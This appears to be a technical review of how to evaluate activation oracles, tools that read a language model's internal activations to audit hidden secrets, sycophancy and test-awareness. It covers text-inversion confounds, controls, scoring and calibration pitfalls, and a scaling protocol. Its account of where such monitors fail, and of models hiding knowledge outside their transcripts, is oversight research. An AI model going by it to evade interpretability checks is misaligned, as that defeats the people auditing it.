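| Designed for reading conversations | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.817 |

The means differ by only 0.032, but the second mixture is 0.142 better at detecting cheating and 0.144 worse on unusual conversations. The first oracle scores 0.829 on sycophancy, far above the near-chance result of Jakkli and colleagues, though the target model, examples and training all differ.

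Test results would be more informative if researchers noted what is new in each test, whether that is the target model, the text, the question or the kind of vector. They should also list the form of the answer, the score for guessing and the score of a simple method such as a probe.

Judging how far a question is from the training data always involves some subjectivity, but experimenters can check by removing the nearest training task and retraining. If an oracle trained without the gender data did much worse on historical figures, its original score would have come more from that data than from a general ability to read activations. Repeating this for each of the seven training datasets would take about 70 GPU-hours on Qwen3-8B, or ten per run.

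## How can a test show that the explainer did more than recover the text?

Suppose a target model reads a review ending with "the film was dull", and an explainer receives the target's activation at the last word. When asked whether the review is positive, the explainer answers no. It may have detected the target's own judgement of the review, or it may have done what researchers call text inversion, recovering those words from the activation and judging them itself, as any language model could.

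Reporting the target's judgement and judging the recovered text give different answers when the target misreads the text. If the target interprets the review "Wonderful, another three hours of this" as praise, an explainer that reports the target's judgement should answer that the review is positive. An explainer that recovers the words and detects the sarcasm will answer that it is negative, and the auditor will miss the target's mistake.

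Context prediction trains text inversion directly. To predict the text before an activation, the explainer has to recover the text the target has processed, and it can predict the following text well by recovering the earlier text and continuing it. More unlabelled text should therefore make an explainer better at inversion, which will raise its scores on any test that inversion can solve, even if it gets no better at reading what the target has inferred. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to inversion.

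An explainer can also answer from its own knowledge, as in the Mount Everest example from SelfIE. This often happens together with text recovery, because an explainer that has recovered the text still needs knowledge to answer a question about it.

### Benchmarks that need no activations

Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined whether existing tests could detect these problems. They define privileged information as what someone can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They took six sets of questions from earlier work on Patchscopes and LatentQA. Each question asks for a fact about something in the text, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product.

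The explainers read activations from a copy of the same model. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy the text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-8B.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer trained on LatentQA | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes | 38 | 27 |
| Text only | 64 | 68 |

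Neither method beat the text-only model on average, though the trained Llama explainer did significantly better on the two sets about athletes. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that the explainer did more than recover the text, although the result doesn't prove that it relied on text inversion.

Text inversion is a realistic explanation only if the activations preserve enough of the text. To test this, Millicent Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations. With the activations of every token, the reconstruction was nearly word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in words and phrases. With a single activation, the best model scored 13. It often kept the sentence structure but lost the details, so "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates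 Stadium in 2005".

The researchers then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions. When the reconstruction used all the activations, the model averaged 64 per cent, the same as the trained explainer, but it did worse than the explainer on the questions about athletes. The scoring may account for part of that gap, because it required the answer to appear within 20 tokens and so penalised wordy answers. The explainer may also have extracted information from the activations that the reconstruction missed.

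### Facts that exist only in the weights

A stricter test uses questions about facts that are absent from the prompt and unknown to the explainer. Millicent Li and colleagues built PersonaQA for this purpose. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned target models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. At test time, they gave the target only "My name is" followed by the person's name, and asked the explainer for one of the attributes.

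The dataset has three versions, which differ in how much an explainer could guess. The scores below are percentages for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Example | Trained explainer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 33 | 23 | 15 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0 | 0 | 0 |

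In the original version, where the attributes suit the names, the explainer trained on LatentQA gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. That would look impressive on its own, but its accuracy was 3 per cent in the shuffled version.

In a further check, the researchers compared the explainer's answers about the model fine-tuned on shuffled facts with the original facts, which that model had never been taught. The countries now matched 94 per cent of the time. The explainer was naming countries that suited the names, regardless of what the model had learnt.

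The scoring mostly explains why Patchscopes appears to do better on the shuffled version. The method inserts the activation at each of the explainer's 32 layers in turn and is marked correct if any of the 32 answers is right. Its only high scores were 24 per cent for sports and 27 per cent for board games, where there are few plausible answers. An ordinary Llama model scored 19 per cent on both with the same number of attempts and no activations.

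The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target recalled between 50 and 92 per cent of the invented facts, depending on the attribute. But the explainer had never seen a word like "Zephyrball", so it could not have learnt to connect any activation with that word. It may have failed because it lacked the vocabulary, even if the activations held the fact.

Millicent Li and colleagues therefore taught an explainer about the invented world before training it on LatentQA. They used a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute, and tested the explainer on 40 people whose biographies it had not read. It now averaged 24 per cent. When it read activations from the original Llama model instead, it averaged 27 per cent. That model had never been taught any of these facts, so the answers must have come from the explainer itself.

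The 24 and 27 per cent figures are not fully comparable, because the second test appears to have used people described in the explainer's training text. With so few possible answers, some correct answers will also have been guesses. But the result shows that an explainer can confidently attribute its own knowledge to a target that lacks it.

This study is strong evidence against the older benchmarks. However, its trained explainers learnt only from the LatentQA dataset of Pan and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether an explainer with broader training could pass the shuffled test.

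### One hundred shuffled personas

Karvonen and colleagues ran that test on activation oracles. They had to rebuild PersonaQA because the original data was not public, and they used only the shuffled version, with 100 people and 50,000 training texts. In this version, the names give no clue to the answers, but the answers are still real foods and sports that the oracle can already name, which avoids the vocabulary problem of the fantasy version.

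The oracles trained on the full mixture answered about 14 per cent of open questions correctly for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Guessing would do worse, because an answer often belongs to only three to five of the 100 people. An oracle that always gave one such answer would be right 3 to 5 per cent of the time, about as often as the untrained open models.

Nobody knows how many of these facts the activations contain, so an oracle that gets 14 per cent right may be missing most of them or finding nearly all of them. The fine-tuned models themselves score over 80 per cent on open questions but about 55 per cent on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that they may retrieve a fact only when asked a familiar kind of question. "My name is Maria Silva" is not a question about food, so the target model may never retrieve her favourite food while reading it. The activations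 would then not contain the answer, and even a perfect explainer would fail.

However, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned target models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracles may access information that the targets can't easily use in that format. If so, at least some of the facts are present in a target's activations when it processes the name.

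A linear probe would normally help to show how much information the activations contain, but three to five examples of each answer are too few to train one. Karvonen and colleagues instead cite the probes of Millicent Li and colleagues, which averaged 25 per cent on the larger fantasy set. That figure is a poor guide to the maximum score here. Those probes were trained on 160 people and had at most ten invented answers to choose from, with one activation from one layer as input. The oracles had to produce real words without a list of options, but their input included activations from the whole prompt. The target model in the probe experiment also recalled only 20 per cent of the countries, so its activations held little country information for a probe to detect. Without countries, the probes' average rises to 27 per cent. The Claude oracle's 35 per cent is higher than either figure, though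 on a different model and dataset.

So neither the low scores nor the probe result shows how well the oracles read activations. The improvement over untrained models is more informative, but some of it could come from learning to answer in the expected form. As with the encoded instruction, giving the oracle the original model's activations for the same 100 names would show how much of the oracle's accuracy depends on fine-tuning.

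### What each control rules out

That comparison keeps the text fixed and changes the target model's weights. Other controls change the explainer's input or replace the explainer, and each rules out something different.

| Control | What the experimenter does | What a clear difference rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activations | Asks the explainer the same question without any activations | The explainer answered from the question and its own knowledge | Text inversion |
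| Text-only model | Gives an ordinary model the same text and question | An ordinary model could have got the answer from the text | The explainer gained from practice on such questions |
| Trained text-only model | Trains a model on the explainer's tasks, with text in place of activations | The advantage comes from practice | The activations save the explainer some reasoning that the text-only model finds hard |
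| Swapped activations | Gives the explainer activations from a different input | The explainer ignored the activations | Text inversion |
| Same tokens, different contexts | Takes activations for identical words from two passages | The explainer recovered only those words | It recovered earlier text |
| Same text, different weights | Runs one prompt through the original and fine-tuned targets | The answer came from the text or the explainer's knowledge | The explainer detected a crude imprint of fine-tuning |

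Comparing an explainer with an ordinary text-only model can be too weak a test, because the explainer may do better only through its training on similar questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a test in which oracles had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle, given the last 50 activations, did better than Qwen3-8B given the full text. But only the oracle had been trained to answer questions about text and activations. Such training can help a good deal by itself. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, fine-tuning improved an explainer's answers to classification questions even without activations.

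Training the text-only model as well removes this advantage. Bauer and colleagues tried this informally early in their project. They trained a text-only model on the same objective as the oracle, but gave it all the text up to the relevant point and no activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran the comparison only once and say they are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence.

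Even a well-replicated tie between the oracle and the text-only model would show that the activations add nothing useful to the text, but not that the oracle ignores the target's internal state. The text-only model starts as a copy of the target, so it can compute much the same activations as it reads and could be using them too. This ambiguity mostly disappears with a fine-tuned target, because a copy of the original model lacks the altered weights and can't reproduce their effects.

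To support a claim about scaling, researchers would need to repeat this control at each amount of training data. If the oracle and the text-only model improved at the same rate with more training data, the oracle might only be getting better at reading comprehension. A growing gap in the oracle's favour would be much better evidence that it had learnt to read activations.

Swapping activations takes less compute because it requires no training. Bauer and colleagues included this test in the grading instructions for their reinforcement-learning experiment, where the grader had to check whether the oracle's answer changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context. If the answer doesn't change, the explainer is clearly not using its input properly. A changed answer is weaker evidence, because an explainer that only recovers words would also give different answers for activations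 from a cookery page and a football report.

The test is harder when the tokens are identical. Suppose the words "so the answer is" occur in one passage of reasoning about a triangle and in another about a train timetable. The explainer receives activations for those four words only. To describe the two problems correctly, it must use information that attention has carried from earlier in each passage. Bauer and colleagues include a test of this kind in AObench and report a significant improvement with their training recipe.

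But the earlier passage is also text, and context prediction trains the explainer to recover preceding words. It could recover "triangle" from the activations and guess the rest. The test therefore rules out reliance on the words at the chosen positions, but it doesn't rule out recovering earlier text from the activations. Even a perfect score would leave many questions open about what the target has concluded.

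A test can also remove clues from the text. In one condition of their Taboo experiments, Bersia and Gaintseva prompted the target to produce controlled or uninformative text, which gives the oracle fewer hints about the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues took a smaller precaution in training by supplying only a single activation in two-thirds of their classification examples, because an oracle given the full sequence could solve many of the tasks by text inversion.

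Linear probes provide a reference level for how readable a property is, so they can show that an explainer has missed information that is present, as with the early layers. But matching a probe doesn't rule out text inversion, because a probe trained on film reviews can score well by detecting words like "dull", however the target model processes them.

Millicent Li and colleagues suggest a further test, using inputs to which the target and the explainer would give different answers. The misread sarcastic review would be a good example. If the explainer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading something that the target added. Such disagreements can arise naturally, so the test doesn't always require planting facts by fine-tuning. The experimenters would still have to check that the explainer hadn't just become less accurate, since random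 errors would sometimes match the target's mistakes.

### When recovering text is enough

Bauer and colleagues argue that an oracle could still be useful for interpretability even if a text-only model matched it on every task. A researcher may want to know whether a particular activation contains a piece of information. Suppose a user gives her name at the start of a long conversation, and the question is whether the target still represents the name at the token where its reply begins. A text-only model can find the name in the transcript, but that doesn't show whether the activation contains it. If an explainer recovers the name from the activation alone, and could not have guessed it, that shows the activation contains the name.

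Failure to recover the name would be weaker evidence. The reconstruction models of Millicent Li and colleagues lost many details when they had only one activation, but some of those details may still have been in the activation, where a probe or a better explainer might find them.

Bauer and colleagues add that oracles would remain useful for auditing different models. In PersonaQA, for example, a text-only copy of the original model cannot learn from the text "My name is Maria Silva" what another model's weights associate with her.

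The argument fails for routine monitoring, as they acknowledge. Someone who monitors a chatbot usually has the transcript, including any written reasoning, and can give it to an ordinary language model. An oracle that only recovers parts of the transcript uses extra compute and may invent details. It also doesn't help when a model has recognised a test or noticed a false statement without writing that down, because the transcript doesn't contain that information.

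## Which choices of scoring and selection change the result?

Two research groups can test the same explainer on the same target model and report different scores because they score its answers differently or choose different settings. Some of these choices change the score as much as a sixteenfold increase in training data does.

### Thresholds

When Bauer and colleagues asked the original activation oracle whether a target model's reasoning was sycophantic, its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83.

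An oracle's margin on a yes-or-no question is its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and the oracle answers "Yes" if the margin is above zero. Accuracy depends on this threshold, whereas the AUROC depends only on how often a true case has a higher margin than a false one, counting ties as half.

Suppose three sycophantic cases have margins of −1, −2 and −3, and three honest ones have margins of −2.5, −4 and −5. All six are negative, so the oracle always answers "No" and is right half the time. The sycophantic cases at −1 and −2 each rank above all three honest cases, and the one at −3 ranks above two of them. Eight of the nine sycophantic–honest pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold from 0 to −2.25 would raise accuracy to five out of six, but finding that threshold requires labelled cases.

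Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC for yes-or-no questions, partly because it is less sensitive to wording. It suits an auditor who has a thousand conversations and can start with those that have the highest margins. It is less informative about a single conversation, because she has no other margins to compare with that one.

They also attribute the near-chance sycophancy result in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* to the oracle's tendency to answer "No", but that result was already an AUROC. If Jakkli and colleagues computed it from the oracle's written answers, this tendency could still explain the result, since an oracle that always writes "No" produces only ties and scores 0.5. If they computed it from the margins, the gap must have another cause, such as different prompts or the small sample of 20.

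The order of the options can also shift the margin, so Donnelly and colleagues asked their question about evaluation or deployment in both orders and averaged the two margins. For example, if an oracle favours whichever option comes last by 1, a true margin of 0.4 towards "evaluation" appears as 1.4 when "evaluation" comes last and −0.6 when it comes first. Averaging the two gives the true margin of 0.4.

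### Tokens and layers

In their main Taboo test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracles activations from the whole prompt. The oracle trained only on system-prompt questions named the secret word 4.4 per cent of the time in this test, but 21.6 per cent of the time when it was given only the activation at the start of the assistant's turn. That is about what the full-mixture oracle, trained on 16 times as many examples, scored with the whole prompt.

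The full-mixture oracle also did noticeably better with the single activation, so the extra data helped. But a comparison that uses only the whole prompt partly measures how well each oracle handles long inputs.

The best input depends on the task. The whole prompt worked better for the encoded instruction and for PersonaQA, while using only the last ten tokens raised the gender score from 97.0 to 99.5 per cent. An auditor looking for an unknown secret can't try several inputs and pick the best, as researchers who know the answers can. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that she use the whole prompt, so scores with that input are a fairer estimate of what she would get, even where a single token does better.

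Whether an oracle appears to beat a text-only model can also depend on how many activations it receives. When Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match text-only Qwen3-8B, and beat it with 50. It also invented details less often when given more activations. But extra activations make the surrounding text easier to recover, so part of the gain may come from text inversion.

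The choice of layer can matter even more. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the Taboo test on four target models in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6 per cent for activations from halfway through the model and 41 per cent for those from three-quarters of the way through, though the oracle had trained on both depths. The 41 per cent may also depend on the prompts, since the same oracle scored 23 per cent at that depth in the main test. With Gemma-2-9B, the word was readable mainly between a quarter and half of the way through. Comparing oracles for different models at one fixed depth may therefore mostly measure where each model represents the word.

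### Choosing the best of several versions

Researchers often try several versions of a test and report the best result. In the jailbreak tests, Huang and colleagues kept the best of three question wordings for each method. Suppose three wordings each have a true success rate of 30 per cent, and researchers try each on 50 cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the three will score about 35.5 per cent on average.

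Much of this bias cancels out when every method gets three attempts, but it remains if a reader compares the only LatentQA decoder with the best of several predictive concept decoders that have different numbers of active concepts.

Researchers usually limit selection bias by making choices on one set of examples and reporting results on another. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and chose between them using separate validation prompts. This removes most of the bias, but choosing between the questions still requires knowing the secrets, so an auditor couldn't do the same with a suspect model.

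The choice of learning rate can also change the result. Karvonen and colleagues compared six learning rates on the evaluation tasks. The oracle trained on the full mixture scored 97 per cent on the gender task. That is 6 points higher than the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions at its best learning rate, and 32 points higher than that same oracle at its second-best rate. Using one learning rate for every dataset favours whichever dataset happens to suit that rate.

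The learning rate for Claude Haiku 3.5 was chosen using tasks like those in training and a group of unfamiliar tasks that were left out of the reported results. This is a better procedure, but no rate was best for every task, because a change that raised scores on yes-or-no questions sometimes lowered them on open-ended ones.

An auditor without labels could fine-tune her own copies of the original model to keep known secrets, choose settings using those copies, and apply the same settings to the suspect model. This works only if her copies resemble the suspect model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) centrally claims that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the model organism, so settings chosen on her copies may not work on the suspect model.

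Chance also affects training, for instance through the random order of the examples. Bauer and colleagues used three random seeds for their main comparisons. If s is the standard deviation between seeds, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between two recipes is about ±2.3s with three seeds per recipe and ±0.9s with ten. With three seeds, the interval around the 0.030 gain from on-policy text would exclude zero if s were 0.01, but not if it were 0.02.

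A large number of test examples can give false reassurance. Torrielli and colleagues collected 6,000 samples per oracle, but these covered only 20 secret words, with 300 samples for each word. Accuracy varied about tenfold between words. If the results for samples of the same word have a correlation of ρ, the 6,000 samples are worth about

6,000 / (1 + 299ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, that is about 194. The researchers therefore also resampled whole words instead of single samples. Their main comparisons between methods came out the same way in over 99 per cent of 1,000 resamples, so those comparisons do not depend on a few easy words.

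### Judges and vague answers

A program can check whether an answer contains the secret word, but open-ended answers usually need a language model as judge. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, an oracle that is right 10 per cent of the time scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 per cent. An oracle that is right 30 per cent of the time scores 34 per cent, so the judge's errors shrink a real gain of 20 points to a measured gain of 16.

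If the judge's error rates stay constant as training data increases, they only flatten the scaling curve. It is a bigger problem if more training changes the style of the answers and the judge scores the new style higher, because scores could then rise even if the answers became no more accurate. Having people grade a random sample of answers at each amount of data would reveal this.

Researchers can estimate how often a judge wrongly accepts an answer by giving it descriptions of a model that lacks the trait it is looking for. In one such check in *The Model Organism Lottery*, a judge looked for a trait about military submarines in an oracle's descriptions of a model with a trait about Italian food. The checks gave upper bounds on the false-positive rate of 2.7 to 6.4 per cent at layer 7 and zero at layer 14. The layer 7 bounds were almost entirely due to one prompt about a dystopian future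 of intelligent machines.

These false-positive rates are low for a single description, but the experiment produced 50 descriptions for each combination of model, layer and prompt. If each had an independent 3.6 per cent chance of a false match, at least one of the 50 would match 1 − 0.964^50 ≈ 84 per cent of the time. The false positives clustered on one prompt, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a test that counts one match among many attempts as a success should score a control model the same way.

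About half of the answers that Jakkli and colleagues examined were vague. Vague answers can hardly be wrong, so a judge may accept too many of them. To penalise them, the judge could compare each answer with its own passage and with another passage of the same kind, and the score would be the first acceptance rate minus the second. If an oracle's answers fit their own passages 60 per cent of the time and other passages 55 per cent of the time, the score is only 5 points and the answers convey very little. Answers with rates of 35 and 3 per cent score 32 points and convey much more, despite fitting their own passages less often.

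Hallucination scores can reward vagueness, because an oracle that makes no definite claims can't invent details. When Bauer and colleagues' new training questions made the answers more specific, hallucinations at first appeared to become more common. They attribute this to the answers containing more definite claims that a judge could reject. Their hallucination score also averages four evaluations, including one on missing information and one on predicting the numbers in an equation, so it can improve even if the oracle invents just as many details.

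### Knowing which answers to trust

An oracle that is often wrong can still be useful if an auditor knows which answers to trust. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each Taboo question and kept an item only if at least 80 per cent of them agreed. This filter kept 19.4 per cent of the items and raised the share of right answers from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent. For every 1,000 items, it would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 283 right ones. The filter is therefore worth using if a false accusation does more harm than a missed secret.

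Answers can agree and still be wrong. An oracle that gives the same few answers regardless of the input, like the one that answered 10 or 12 to every arithmetic problem, could easily pass the filter.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of attaching a confidence to an oracle's answer:

- the probability the oracle gives to the word it wrote
- the share of 20 sampled answers that agree
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is
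- the probability it gives to "very high" when it must choose among five confidence labels
- forced choice, which scores each of the 20 possible secret words and picks the most probable.

Besides accuracy, they measured whether the confidence could serve as a probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into ten bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

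where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 80 per cent but only 60 per cent of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 30 per cent and 30 per cent are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. An oracle could get an ECE near zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, which would not help anyone choose between answers. The researchers therefore also report the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

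| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Five labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The numbers the oracles wrote were useless as a measure of their reliability. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. But the probabilities it assigned to the five labels did contain some information about its reliability.

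Forced choice more than doubled accuracy for two of the oracles. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates and were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". In 32 to 48 per cent of these cases, the oracles picked the right word under forced choice. Free-text accuracy therefore understates what the oracles can extract, but the list of candidates also helps them a lot, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list.

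Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement among samples as a measure of confidence. The meaning of a given level of agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. For Qwen3-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.057 at a temperature of 1 but 0.334 at 0.3, where the samples agreed too often. A threshold of eight matching answers out of ten therefore can't simply be reused at another temperature or with another model. Five labelled secret words were enough to choose a good temperature.

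Labels may help less when the secrets are new. The researchers also rescaled the written word's probability to match the oracle's accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, one form of rescaling cut the ECE from 0.258 to 0.018 when the samples were split at random into one half for fitting and one for testing. When the two halves contained different secret words, it cut the ECE only from 0.172 to 0.128. A validation set that shares its secrets with the test set can therefore make a method look more reliable than it would be in an audit. These results all come from one task and from oracles trained with one recipe, so other kinds of question might favour a different method.

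### A protocol for testing a scaling claim

Researchers could test whether more unlabelled text improves activation oracles by keeping the 400,000 labelled examples of Karvonen and colleagues and varying only the number of context-prediction examples. They might double that number at each step, from 75,000 to 2.4 million, which would space the points evenly on a logarithmic scale. Huang and colleagues also doubled the amount of text at each step.

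Everything else, including the software, should stay the same. Torrielli and colleagues found that one version of a widely used attention routine changed the activations of Qwen3.6-27B, reducing their cosine similarity to the reference to between 0.87 and 0.97. The model's generated text did not change, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

Each dataset size needs its own complete training run. Intermediate checkpoints from the longest run are a poor substitute, because the learning rate is still fairly high at that point and only falls to zero by the end of a complete run. Runs with more data also have more training steps, so a second series could repeat the smaller datasets until all runs had the same number of steps. This would separate the effect of new text from that of longer training.

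Researchers should choose the learning rate separately for each amount of data, using validation tasks whose secrets and subjects differ from those in the test. They should then run at least three seeds at that rate, and more if the gains are small compared with the differences between seeds.

The researchers should fix the tasks, question wordings, tokens, layers and judging instructions before seeing any test results. Choosing a wording because it worked well for the largest run would favour that run. The tasks also need room for scores to improve, unlike the risky-advice test, which has an effective ceiling of 2.

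In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues call for two standard checks: tasks that text inversion cannot solve, and a run without activations. At each amount of data, a scaling test should include both checks and the trained text-only model.

The compute needed would be manageable. At ten GPU-hours per million examples for Qwen3-8B, one run at each of the six amounts of data would take about 71 GPU-hours. Trying three learning rates and adding two seeds at the best one would raise the total to about 356. Training a text-only model alongside each oracle would roughly double that to a little over 700 GPU-hours, compared with 576 for the natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B.

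The researchers could then fit a curve to the scores at the five smaller amounts and use it to predict the score at 2.4 million examples. An accurate prediction on unfamiliar tasks would be good evidence of a scaling law, while a score well below the prediction would suggest that the benefit of more text was levelling off. To compare two training recipes, they would need a curve for each. Bauer and colleagues consider the ranking of their recipes stable at 50 million tokens. But rankings can change with more data, as they did when sparse autoencoders overtook predictive concept decoders.
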